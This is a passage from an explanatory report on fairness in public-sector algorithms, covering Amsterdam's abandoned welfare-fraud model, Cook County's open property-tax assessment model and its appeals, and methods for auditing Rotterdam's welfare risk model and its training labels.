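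A common way to set such weights is to ask how many cases each combination would have if nationality and label were unrelated. Suppose the data hold 1,000 people from each group, and 470 Western and 600 non-Western people are "worthy". Overall that is 1,070 out of 2,000, so each group would have 535 if the two were unrelated. The weight is 535 divided by the actual number, and likewise for "not worthy":

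| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, "worthy" | 470 | 1.14 | 535 |
| Western, "not worthy" | 530 | 0.88 | 465 |
| Non-Western, "worthy" | 600 | 0.89 | 535 |
| Non-Western, "not worthy" | 400 | 1.16 | 465 |

The program then trains the model as before, but uses these weights when averaging errors in a bin. If non-Western applicants more often have four addresses, part of that entry's 0.5 may have come from the link between nationality and the label, and that part now shrinks. The city needs to know people's nationality only for training, because a new applicant's score still depends on the same 15 features.

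On the test data, this made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. According to the register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

But reweighting does not correct any label. If investigators wrongly labelled 100 non-Western people "worthy", those people keep that label at a weight of 0.89, as do those labelled correctly. The weights would also be the same if the two groups really differed. Weerts makes a similar point about hiring. Even if an employer suspects that prejudice influenced past decisions, it doesn't know which CVs were affected, so equalising error rates might reach the right people only by luck. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview in her university's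 magazine, Cursor, she says of equal selection that "there are a billion ways to achieve that", many of them unrelated to the reason for wanting it.

As a side effect, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share of wrong flags grew substantially. Full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than others, were also put at an even greater disadvantage. The city had not noticed this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such combinations would be hard to detect.

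### The pilot

The city then tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The Algorithm Register dates the trial from April to July, the City of Amsterdam's overview from April to August, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. Officials had originally planned to start in March.

This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations, and the chance that an investigation was warranted hardly changed. In its overview, the city reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and because the model replaced manual screening during the pilot, there were no manually screened applications from the same period for comparison.

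The extra investigations probably happened because the model was trained on data in which half the cases were "worthy", so it overestimated the risk in a population where few were. If the true share was 7%, the rate at which caseworkers flagged people, and the training cases were otherwise typical, a score of 0.56 meant a real probability of about 9%. (The score gives odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27, and multiplying by 0.07/0.93 reduces them to 0.096.) To flag only people with a real probability above 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

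Nobody has established why the bias changed direction, and a low cut-off does not explain it. The weights came from people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, so the weights may have overcorrected among ordinary applicants. The mix of applicants may also have changed, or staff may have judged the flagged applications differently once the outcome had consequences.

The reversal could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would appear almost one time in five. The pilot is therefore poor evidence that biased labels, or reweighting, produced the reversal. It does show that balanced results on test data did not guarantee balanced results in use.

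The human checks caught individual mistakes, since a flag counted as wrong only after a person had reviewed the application and disagreed. But they could not prevent the burden of being investigated, which the city was trying to distribute fairly. Weerts notes that, under Dutch discrimination law, selecting someone for a check is a disadvantage even if no penalty follows. If investigators clear Samir and the city pays his benefit, he has no refusal to appeal. Employees who reviewed one file at a time, like the doctors at the American hospital, could also easily miss a pattern that the city found by adding up the outcomes for each group.

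The reviewers answered the same question as the staff who had labelled the training data and may have shared their view of what looked suspicious, so the reviews were not an independent test of the labels either.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end in autumn 2024, later than the other accounts.) The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

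Some of those involved thought stopping the pilot was a mistake. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that stopping was also a decision to go back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

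They are right that caseworkers could not have met Groot Wassink's condition. Nothing in the pilot shows that the manual process is fairer, and with a model the city could at least count the errors and change the cut-off. De Zwart's point about benefit is harder to answer. If Smart Check found mistakes no more reliably than caseworkers did, as the journalists concluded, applicants would have faced the risk of a new bias for very little benefit.

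Elisabeth IJmker, a council member who learned of the project only in the month it was due to launch, thought the technical protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. De Zwart asked why the city did not instead look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Biased labels could also distort a model built for that purpose, but a person it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

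Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the pilot's results. She said the council had always considered the manual process discriminatory too. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

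## Property tax in Cook County: a published model and mass appeals

Amsterdam gave up its model and went back to caseworkers, but Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, has used a machine-learning model since 2021 to estimate what each home is worth for tax purposes. Anyone can download the model's code and data. The county's Assessor, the elected official responsible for these estimates, used to rely on unpublished formulas and staff adjustments. Owners can look up the facts the model used about their home in the Assessor's office's *Residential Modeling Characteristics (Chicago)*. They can also appeal twice a year, and hundreds of thousands of owners appeal each year.

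The model learns from recent sales, with the price as the label. When a home sells, the county can therefore compare its estimate with a price its own staff did not set. Amsterdam could not make this kind of comparison.

### How an assessed value becomes a tax bill

The Assessor estimates a home's market value and sets the assessed value at 10% of that. Schools, parks and other local bodies decide how much money they need, and owners share the cost in proportion to their assessed values, apart from exemptions.

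Suppose a district needs $10,000 from two homes, one worth $200,000 and the other $600,000. If the Assessor values both correctly, the owners pay $2,500 and $7,500, which is 1.25% of each home's value. If the Assessor values them at $240,000 and $560,000, the bills are $3,000 and $7,000, or 1.5% and 1.17% of what the homes are actually worth. Assessments like these are regressive, meaning owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax.

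If the second owner appeals and gets the value cut to $480,000, that owner's bill falls to $6,667. The first owner's bill rises to $3,333, even though the first home's assessed value has not changed.

### Two kinds of averaging

Assessments can be regressive even when no one is prejudiced. As Smith, Harvey and colleagues explain in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), buyers can walk through a house and read an inspector's report, while most assessors have only a short list of facts about it. Two houses of the same size and age might sell for $250,000 and $150,000 because the first has a new kitchen and the second has a leaking roof. A model without those facts would value both at $200,000, which is 20% too little for the first house and 33% too much for the second. From 2018 to 2023, 98% of the counties that Smith and colleagues studied had regressive assessments.

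Some assessors have deliberately set unfair property values. After Black residents of Edwards, Mississippi, organised boycotts in 1966, the local assessor raised the assessed values of Black-owned homes ten times as much as those of white-owned homes. In Cook County, assessors took bribes to lower the assessed values of expensive properties.

Liu attributes much of the problem in Cook County to two kinds of averaging in the system the county used until 2018. The first was averaging across prices. The assessor's office fitted one linear regression for each township, with the same weights for every home there. If an extra square foot adds $200 to the price in the richer parts of a township and $80 in the poorer parts, a single weight of $150 overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones.

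The second was that the regressions captured location mainly through a neighbourhood average. Suppose two homes would each sell for $300,000, but most homes around the first cost $200,000 and most around the second cost $400,000. The old system would tend to value the first home below its price and the second above it.

Homes in minority neighbourhoods were often cheap, so averaging across prices overvalued them. In 2018 and 2019, Chicago neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had higher assessments relative to sale prices. But of two homes with the same price, the one in the neighbourhood with more minority residents tended to have the lower assessment, because the homes around it were cheaper.

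Staff also adjusted individual values by hand without keeping proper records. The office used to release its models only in response to information requests or court orders, according to its *Cook County Assessor’s Office Publicly Releases Residential Assessment Code and Models*. ProPublica reports that an independent study of assessments from 2014 to 2016 described "a very regressive system" that moved wealth from owners of cheaper homes to owners of expensive ones.

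### The reform in Chicago

Voters elected a new Assessor, Fritz Kaegi, in 2018. In a talk that Posit (2023) published, the office's data staff describe replacing the old closed model with an open, county-wide one built from decision trees. Like Smart Check, it improves its predictions in many small steps, but each step can combine several features, so a second bathroom can add more value in one area than in another. The model also uses more precise location data, such as flood risk, airport noise and distance to public transport.

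The county reassesses one of its three regions each year and leaves the values in the other two mostly unchanged. Chicago therefore got the new model in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu used these delays to estimate the model's effect on regressivity, which the study measures with

ln(A/P) = a + b × ln(P),

where P is a home's sale price and A is the Assessor's estimate of its market value. The price slope, b, is zero if cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio of estimate to price, and negative if assessments are regressive. In 2020 Chicago's slope was about −0.43, among homes in areas with the same share of Black and Hispanic residents. If one home sold for twice as much as another, its ratio was therefore typically 26% lower.

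A comparison of Chicago before and after 2021 could mistake a change in the housing market for an effect of the model. Liu therefore calculated

effect = (change in Chicago's slope) − (change in the suburbs' slope).

The data cover 176,567 sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2022, and Liu compared homes only within the same township and quarter. The method assumes that, without the reform, Chicago's slope would have changed in the same way as the suburbs'. The two slopes had moved roughly in parallel before 2021.

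Over the next two years, the reform raised Chicago's slope by an average of 0.216, which removed about half of the regressivity. A home at twice the price of another now had a ratio about 14% lower, instead of 26% lower. In Liu's illustration, the estimate for a $200,000 home falls by about $39,000 relative to a $543,000 home. If that change came entirely from lowering the cheaper home's value, its owner would save about $660 a year in tax. The improvement appeared in the first quarter and did not fade.

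Other evidence supports the explanation about averaging. The homes' own features did not explain all of the variation in Chicago's values. In 2018, neighbourhood averages and more precise location data accounted for similar amounts of the remaining variation. By 2021, the precise data accounted for about twice as much. There was no similar change in the suburbs.

The values also became more accurate. The average gap between estimate and sale price fell from 40.0% of the price in 2018 to 28.0% in 2021. The new values account for roughly seven of those twelve percentage points, since Liu's figures show that the old values would have been off by about 35% on average for homes sold in 2021. In the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods, the error fell from 86% to 44%, but with the old values it would still have fallen to 50%, presumably because prices there had risen towards values that used to be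 far too high.

### How certain the estimates are

The study's main weakness is that it has only three regions. Liu's preferred method tries to allow for this and gives a p-value of 0.03 for the effect of 0.216. Without the adjustment for racial make-up, the effect is 0.186 and the p-value is 0.08. Liu also repeated the analysis treating each region in turn as the one that got the new model in 2021. Chicago had the largest effect, but with three regions that would happen by chance one time in three.

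The office also changed its staff and working methods, which could have caused the improvement. But when the new administration reassessed the northern suburbs in 2019 and the southern suburbs in 2020, still using older kinds of model, the slope rose by at most about 0.05.

The effect of a correction that the office applied only in 2021 is harder to separate from the effect of the model. The office sorted the homes in each township into fifths by predicted value and moved each fifth towards recent sale prices, which flattens the slope by design. It left this step out of Chicago's next reassessment, in 2024. The slope, unadjusted for racial make-up, was −0.44 in 2018, −0.20 in 2021 and −0.29 in 2024, so about two-thirds of the improvement remained.

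The evidence on race is weaker. In 2020, a home in an entirely minority neighbourhood had a ratio about 34% lower than an equally priced home in an entirely white one. The reform narrowed this difference, raising the slope for minority share by 0.130 from −0.415, but the p-value was 0.12. Smaller changes in the same direction followed three suburban reassessments, one of which used the older models. When Liu compared only homes in the same neighbourhood, the effect fell to 0.057 and was not statistically significant, although racial make-up varies little within a neighbourhood.

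This change also raised the values of homes in minority neighbourhoods relative to equally priced homes elsewhere. If their owners benefited, it was because the other change lowered the values of cheap homes.

### The suburbs and a moving market

The new model did not reduce regressivity when it was first used in the suburbs. The slopes below compare the old and new values of the same homes, without adjusting for racial make-up. The errors are for the new values set at each region's previous reassessment and at this one.

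| Region | Year | Slope with old values | Slope with new values | Average error, previous reassessment | Average error, this reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2021 | −0.39 | −0.20 | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| Northern suburbs | 2022 | −0.23 | −0.21 | 17.1% | 15.9% |
| Southern suburbs | 2023 | −0.39 | −0.43 | 26.7% | 26.7% |

Liu compared the north and south with other regions and estimated effects of 0.042 in the north and 0.007 in the south. The standard errors were about 0.03, so neither effect was distinguishable from zero. In the north, the old values were already fairly accurate, so the model had little to correct.

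Assessments in the southern suburbs were as regressive as Chicago's in 2017, but changes in house prices had since removed part of the problem. Suppose the Assessor valued a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000, or 120% and 90% of their prices. If the first home's price then doubles and the second's rises by a quarter while the assessments stay fixed, the ratios become 60% and 72%, and the cheaper home is taxed more lightly relative to its price. Prices in the southern suburbs followed a similar pattern between 2017 and 2022, nearly doubling in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rising by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. By 2022 cheaper neighbourhoods no longer had higher ratios than expensive ones, although regressivity within neighbourhoods remained.

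The boom in the cheap neighbourhoods then stalled in 2023, just as the new model took effect. The model had set values in each neighbourhood at roughly the level prices had reached, which turned out to be too high where prices had been rising fastest. Chicago's better result was partly due to timing, because prices in its cheap neighbourhoods kept rising after the 2021 reassessment, which left the new values there too low and made the assessments less regressive.

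The reason accuracy did not improve in the south is less clear. Liu built substitute models from the Assessor's published data and found that a flexible model did slightly worse than a simple one in 2023, with an error of 26.6% compared with 25.9%. The flexible model may have followed the old price trend too closely, but these were not the county's own models.

Liu calls such movements "fairness drift". They complicate any audit that runs on a fixed schedule, and they mean that a later reassessment can have a different effect from the first. In the northern suburbs, the slope drifted from −0.21 in 2022 to −0.30 in 2025, and the 2025 reassessment, which used the same kind of model, brought it back to −0.19.

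### Who appeals and who wins

Owners have a month to appeal to the Assessor after the office sends out its values, and then another month to appeal to a separate body, the Cook County Board of Review. The Board can correct the Assessor's values and calls itself "a critical check" (Cook County Board of Review, 2026). Owners who are still dissatisfied can go to a state board or a court, but those cases can take years.

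A homeowner here is in a much better position than Lena or Eric Loomis. The dispute is about what the home would sell for, and the owner can offer recent sales of similar homes as evidence without understanding the model. But owners have no reason to appeal a value that is too low, and the Board almost never raises one. Appeals therefore correct only values that are too high, and only for owners who file.

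Cook County Treasurer's Office's *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025) examined more than two million appeals from 2021 to 2023. For homes, it found large differences by neighbourhood income:

| Median household income | Assessments appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Fall in total home values from appeals | Rise in home tax bills from all appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 11% | 38% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
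| $50,000–$74,999 | 19% | 36% | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| $75,000–$99,999 | 25% | 38% | 1.4% | 7.5% |
| $100,000–$149,999 | 35% | 40% | 2.4% | 6.4% |
| $150,000 or more | 46% | 44% | 3.3% | 5.2% |

Owners appealed 36% of assessments in majority-white neighbourhoods, 14% in majority-Latino ones and 11% in majority-Black ones. The gap remained even among neighbourhoods with similar incomes. In reassessment years, owners who appealed got fairly similar average reductions (7.0%, 6.7% and 7.5% respectively), so most of the inequality came from differences in who filed. Condominium associations account for some of the difference in filing, because they often appeal for a whole building and many of their buildings are in richer areas. The 2021 reassessment also lowered many values in poorer parts of Chicago, which gave owners there less reason to appeal.

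The same pattern holds for home values. Liu found that the owner of a home assessed at about 2.7 times the value of another was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal to the Assessor, compared with an average appeal rate of 13%. Among those who appealed, the owner of the more valuable home was 23 percentage points more likely to get a reduction. Owners in minority neighbourhoods were less likely to appeal or to hire a professional, but those who did appeal got somewhat larger reductions than owners of similarly valued homes elsewhere.

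Smith and colleagues point out that appeals can make assessments both more accurate and more regressive. If the owner of an overvalued mansion wins an appeal while hundreds of bungalows stay overvalued, the average error falls but the bungalows' owners pay a larger share of the tax.

The bills in the table rose mostly because businesses won about 90% of all reductions and shifted about $1.9 billion in tax onto homes over three years. Poorer neighbourhoods also tend to have more business property, so the last column does not measure only inequality between homeowners. Some of the shift was justified. The Treasurer's Office cites a 2024 study which concluded that the Assessor had overvalued Chicago's businesses as a whole and that the Board's reductions brought them to about the right level. *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment* (Cook County Assessor's Office,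 2026) reports that the shift in the northern suburbs was smaller in 2025 than before.

### Whether appeals undid the reform

The Treasurer's Office concluded, as a *Chicago Tribune* investigation had in 2017, that appeals made the tax more regressive. Liu repeated the analysis of Chicago's reform using the values after each stage of appeal and found almost no difference. The reform raised the price slope by 0.216 before appeals, 0.219 after appeals to the Assessor and 0.216 after the Board's decisions.

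Both findings can be correct. Liu measured how much the reform changed the slope among single-family homes in the same township. The Treasurer's Office compared whole neighbourhoods across the county and included condominiums and businesses. Appeals also changed the value of only about 15% of the homes sold in Liu's data, and the average reduction across all sales was 1.2%, far too little to offset the change the reform produced.

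Even the Treasurer's figures suggest that unequal appeals among homeowners had a smaller effect than the reform. In Chicago's 2021 reassessment, appeals lowered total assessed home values by 2.1% in the poorest neighbourhoods and 6.9% in the richest. Appeals therefore raised assessed values in the poorest neighbourhoods by about 5% relative to the richest. The reform lowered the assessed value of a $200,000 home by about 19% relative to a $543,000 one. A 5% increase still matters to a poor household, especially if business appeals have already raised its bill.

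Appeals did not fix the old system. Owners filed more than 1.1 million appeals with the Assessor over homes from 2015 to 2017, yet Chicago's new values in 2018 were still strongly regressive. In 2020, appeals barely changed the city's slope, which was −0.430 before them and −0.433 after both stages. Journalists and researchers documented the pattern by comparing thousands of assessments with sale prices, and a new Assessor changed the system.

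Chicago's model reduced a disparity that the county's staff had produced and its appeals had left in place, which is good evidence that a model trained on past data need not preserve past disparities. The Real Deal (2025) reports that Christopher Berry of the University of Chicago found fairness between homes within industry standards for the first time in years, although homes as a whole were undervalued.

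Smith and colleagues found a similar relationship elsewhere. They trained two simple models for each of 2,059 counties, one with three facts about each property and one with all the available facts. Accuracy and fairness both differed significantly between the models in 908 counties, and the model with all the facts was better on both in 907 of them. These were simulations, and a model that starts out better may improve less.

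### Sale prices as labels

The reform worked partly because the model was trained on sale prices rather than the Assessor's old values. If it had been trained to predict those values, it would have copied their regressivity, as the program at St George's copied the selectors' bias.

The tax is meant to follow market value, which the law defines as the price a home would fetch in a sale between strangers. For homes that sell, the label is the sale price, so it closely matches the target. But sale prices also contain historical bias, because they accurately record a segregated housing market. Smith and colleagues note that this segregation and unequal wealth make non-white Americans more likely to own cheaper homes.

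Suppose a home sells for $200,000 but would be worth $300,000 without past discrimination. At Chicago's 2022 tax rate of 1.69%, the lower value saves the owner about $1,690 a year in tax but leaves them with $100,000 less wealth. Neither a perfectly accurate model nor an appeal could recover that loss, because $200,000 is the correct value.

Low home prices can also raise the tax rate. ABC7 Chicago's *'Highballed'* explains that Illinois relies heavily on local property taxes to pay for schools, so the southern suburbs have higher rates than the north, which has more valuable homes and more businesses. If two towns each need $10 million, one with $1 billion of property can charge 1%, while one with $400 million must charge 2.5%. The owner of a $200,000 home then pays $2,000 in the first town and $5,000 in the second, even if every assessment is correct. Liu's slopes compare homes within a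 township, so they mostly leave out these differences.

Segregation can even make a proxy useful to the people it identifies. Smith and colleagues added census data such as neighbourhood income and education, but not race, to models built on counties' existing assessments. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 counties, and both improved in 229 of them. On average, estimated values fell in areas where more than about 30% of residents were Black. The models had become better at predicting the lower prices there, and a lower estimate means a lower tax bill. But if a bank used the same estimate to decide how much to lend against the home, the owner could borrow less.

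Sale prices are also selective labels, since most homes don't sell in a given year. Smith and colleagues found no significant differences between sold homes and all assessed homes in the characteristics they compared, but data of this kind include little about a home's condition. In *Brace For Impact*, Quig and Nitkin (2025) report that assessments doubled for 37,000 homes in historically neglected parts of Chicago, partly because of investors. Liu tracked homes that sold more than once and found that 40 to 50% of the pairs of sales in the cheapest neighbourhoods looked like renovations for a quick resale. A model without data on interior condition may use the price of a renovated house to value the unrenovated one next door.

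An appeal can fix that mistake, because the owner can show that the house still has its old kitchen and a leaking roof. But owners in West Englewood, a poor and mostly Black area in the south of the city, appealed only 3.4% of their assessments in 2021.

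## Auditing the training data: Rotterdam and the methods available

Anyone can download Cook County's model and its data, but cities that use models to look for welfare fraud rarely give outsiders similar access. Rotterdam is the best-known exception, and part of its release was accidental.

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare, and the city re-examines some of them each year. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture to choose many of these people. The model used 315 features to score each person from 0 to 1, and the city usually investigated the 1,000 or so people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. Small errors could cost people part or all of their benefit.

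### How outsiders got the data

The journalists who later audited Amsterdam's model spent two years investigating Rotterdam's. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) says they made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. It also sent a list of the features and its own performance tests, and it sent the trained model when it faced possible court action.

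The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page with a chart of each feature's distribution. When the journalists looked at the page's source code, they found the real rows of data behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed the mistake and asked them to delete the rows, which they decided to do after publication. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) points out that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

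The rows did not include the labels, so the journalists could study how the model scored people and whose data it was trained on, but not whether it made more mistakes about one group than another.

### What the model and the data revealed

The data covered roughly 12,700 people whom the city had investigated. The city had picked some at random and others because of anonymous tips, earlier risk scores or "theme" investigations, which might cover all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The label recorded whether the investigation had found a violation of the rules, deliberate or not.

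To test the effect of sex, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and scored both. The women were 1.25 times as likely to fall in the high-risk group. When the 20 or so language features were all set to poor Dutch, people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as when they were all set to good Dutch. Combining several characteristics had a larger effect, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

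Other features recorded caseworkers' impressions, such as how a person looked or coped with pressure. The city reduced caseworkers' free-text notes to whether a note existed, according to *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent committee's advice on the model. A compliment therefore counted the same as a complaint.

The city's own tests found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks found violations in about 21% of people. If "accurate" means the share of flags that were right, about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged had broken a rule and 68 had not.

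An auditor with only the model file could have found the effects of sex and language by scoring invented people. The shortage of young people was visible only in the training data. People under 27 made up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have included about 880 of them, but the actual one had 52. Yet age was by far the model's most important feature, and younger people got higher scores.

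If half of those 52 people had a violation on record, the margin of error would give a range of about 36% to 64%. With 880 people, the range would be 47% to 53%. This calculation assumes that the city picked the 52 at random. If many came from tips or one theme investigation, the model might learn very little from them about other young people.

The data also contained a language code, 0, that the city could not explain. People with this code were over-represented in the high-risk group.

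Rotterdam could have found some of this itself. Its code included a script to check whether groups such as women were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. *Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that staff were not yet widely aware of the need to use algorithms ethically. The city later ran its own tests, found bias, changed the features four times and stopped using the model. According to the Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, the city then looked into an improved model but concluded that it could not currently develop one that fitted its policy.

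### Tracing where the labels came from

An auditor with full access could check much more than the journalists could. The easiest check is to find out who made each label, under what rule, on what evidence, and why they were looking at that person. In Rotterdam, this would have raised doubts about the word "fraud". The Municipality of Rotterdam (2023) told its council that a re-examination was a periodic interview, not a fraud investigation. Someone with a positive label might just have forgotten to report a new flatmate.

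The auditor then compares the labels by method of selection. Lighthouse Reports warned that differences in how the city picked people could create a false link between sex and fraud. Suppose tips lead to a violation 60% of the time and theme investigations 40% of the time, for men and women alike. If the city selects 700 of 1,000 women through tips, but only 300 of 1,000 men, the records look like this:

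| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found through tips | 420 of 700 | 180 of 300 |
| Violations found through theme investigations | 120 of 300 | 280 of 700 |
| All violations | 540 of 1,000 | 460 of 1,000 |

A model trained without data on how the city selected each person would learn that women break the rules more often. An auditor who has that data can see that they don't by reading each row of the table separately. The journalists could not tell which people in the file came from the random sample.

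Auditors can compare labels by investigator in the same way. If cases are assigned at random, as they often are to judges, large differences between investigators' labels come from the investigators rather than the cases. But if all the investigators are equally strict with the same group, comparing them will not reveal that strictness.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, extend this tracing to the features. They connect Rotterdam's interest in family life to older Dutch ideas about who deserves welfare, including publicly funded research in the 1970s that linked Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on benefits. They argue that a city could do this kind of analysis before it uses a model on anyone.

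That is an advantage over testing a finished system, but a suspicious feature may have little effect on the scores. On a scale where age had an importance of 100, being married to one's partner rated 1.10 and the number of past unmarried partners rated 0.45. Someone still has to test the model to find out which features matter.

Good documentation would make the tracing easier. Ceccon and colleagues note that most well-known frameworks for documenting datasets are qualitative. One exception, by Holland and colleagues (2020), emphasises correlations between columns as a way to spot anomalies. Such a check might reveal an odd link between sex and label, but to explain it an auditor would still need to know how the cases got into the file.

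### Comparing the file with the population

To check representation, the auditor divides a group's share of the training data by its share of the people the model will score. For Rotterdam's under-27s this is 0.4% divided by 6.93%, or about 0.06, where 1 would be proportionate. The calculation is worth repeating for combinations such as young migrant women, because the data can include enough women and enough migrants but very few migrant women.

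The auditor needs figures for the whole population, which may not be available. Rotterdam, for example, refused to tell the journalists how many of its welfare recipients had a migration background. Even if a group has the right number of rows, their labels could all be wrong.

Missing records may also do less harm than people expect. Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the disadvantaged group's training records from seven datasets, two of them medical images, and compared how often the models correctly identified positive cases in each group. The gap between the groups changed by at most 3 percentage points. Even when they removed the whole group, the gap widened significantly in only two of eight comparisons, from 8 to 21 points for women in the income data and from 1 to 6 points for women in a set of chest X-rays.

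Having only 52 young people in Rotterdam's training data could still be harmful. The researchers left the protected characteristic out of the features, so their models could apply what they had learned about one group to the other. Rotterdam's model used age directly, so it had to learn from those 52 people what being under 27 indicated.

### Testing for proxies

The proxy test, in which a second model predicts the protected characteristic from the other features, can also show how many features would have to be removed. The auditor removes the strongest predictor and repeats the test until the second model does no better than chance.

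Auditing the training data would have been useful when Rotterdam revised its features in 2021. The city removed sex and several language features but kept "age at first childbirth", which it calculated from the ages of a mother and her oldest child.

The test requires data on the protected characteristic for at least a sample of people, and it does not show whether the labels are right. Ceccon and colleagues could predict sex from the chest X-rays almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998. Such a strong proxy is no reason to distrust a diagnosis, but it becomes dangerous when the labels are wrong for one group.

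### Comparing labels for people with the same evidence

An auditor can test the labels themselves by comparing them with evidence that did not come from the people who made them. The audit of the American health-care score used medical records for this. A welfare office might use bank data that it collects in the same way from everyone.

Suppose it sorts people by the size of their undeclared deposits and compares how often investigators recorded a violation:

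| Undeclared deposits | Share of everyone | Violation recorded, Dutch | Violation recorded, non-Dutch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Up to €500 | 30% | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Over €500 | 20% | 85% | 87% | 2 points |

The average gap, weighted by the share of people in each row, is

0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.9 points.

The gap is widest for small deposits, where an investigator has the most discretion to decide whether the money is a gift, a loan or income. It almost disappears when the evidence is clear. Real differences in behaviour could produce the same pattern, but the pattern would still give the auditor a good reason to look at the files with small deposits first.

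The comparison can be misleading if the groups differ in something that bank data do not show. For instance, if more people in one group lived with an unreported partner, investigators might be right to record more violations for that group. The auditor would need separate evidence on living arrangements to rule this out.

### Relabelling files without knowing whose they are

Experts can reread a sample of files with names, nationality, sex and the old label removed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives useful guidance on choosing the sample, although it deals with labels made by AI. Its application used a language model to label job advertisements as remote or not, in order to estimate how remote work related to pay. About 95% of the advertisements labelled remote really were, but the estimate was almost 40% too low because the model had missed other remote jobs.

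An auditor who rereads only the positive cases would miss errors like these, so the sample has to include both labels. The paper also requires that readers not see the pay, since high pay might lead them to call a job remote. In a welfare audit, the auditor would have to hide nationality from readers for the same reason.

Suppose a city has 2,000 files for each group, and experts reread 100 files with each label from each group:

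| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Files labelled "violation" | 940 | 1,200 |
| Labels overturned, out of 100 reread | 8 | 20 |
| Files labelled "no violation" | 1,060 | 800 |
| Labels overturned, out of 100 reread | 6 | 5 |
| Violation rate in the old labels | 47% | 60% |
| Estimated violation rate after relabelling | 46% | 50% |

For non-Dutch people, the estimate is 80% of 1,200 plus 5% of 800, or 1,000 violations in 2,000 files. The gap between the groups shrinks from 13 points to about 4. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the old gap was clearly too large, but 400 files are not enough to show whether any real difference remains.

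Hiding someone's identity is difficult when the file mentions an interpreter or a transfer to relatives abroad. More seriously, the experts see only what the first investigator collected. If investigators searched non-Dutch people's homes more thoroughly, they would have found more violations there. Experts who read those files blind would correctly confirm those violations, but the labels would still exaggerate the difference between the groups.

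### Investigating people at random

None of these checks covers people the city never investigated. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, an article on how Dutch municipalities handle AI, suggests that Rotterdam should have used data on all its welfare recipients. That would have fixed the shortage of young people in the data, but recipients who were never investigated have no label.

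A random sample solves this problem because people are not chosen on suspicion. The auditor calculates the violation rate for each group in the sample, then compares the difference between groups with the difference in the training data. Violation rates in the two datasets can differ greatly. Rotterdam had found violations in about half of the people in its training data but only 21% of those it picked at random.

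At a rate of 21%, a sample of 1,000 people would contain about 210 violations. If the sample were split evenly between two groups, the margin of error for the difference in their violation rates would be about 5 points. Amsterdam's officials faced a harder problem, because actual fraud there was much rarer. Rotterdam's 21% includes honest mistakes, and a random sample there would also contain far fewer cases of deliberate fraud than total violations.

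El Aazani and colleagues recommend continuing to take random samples for as long as a city profiles people, to monitor bias and break feedback loops. Rotterdam already took random samples, so marking those cases in its data would have taken little extra work.

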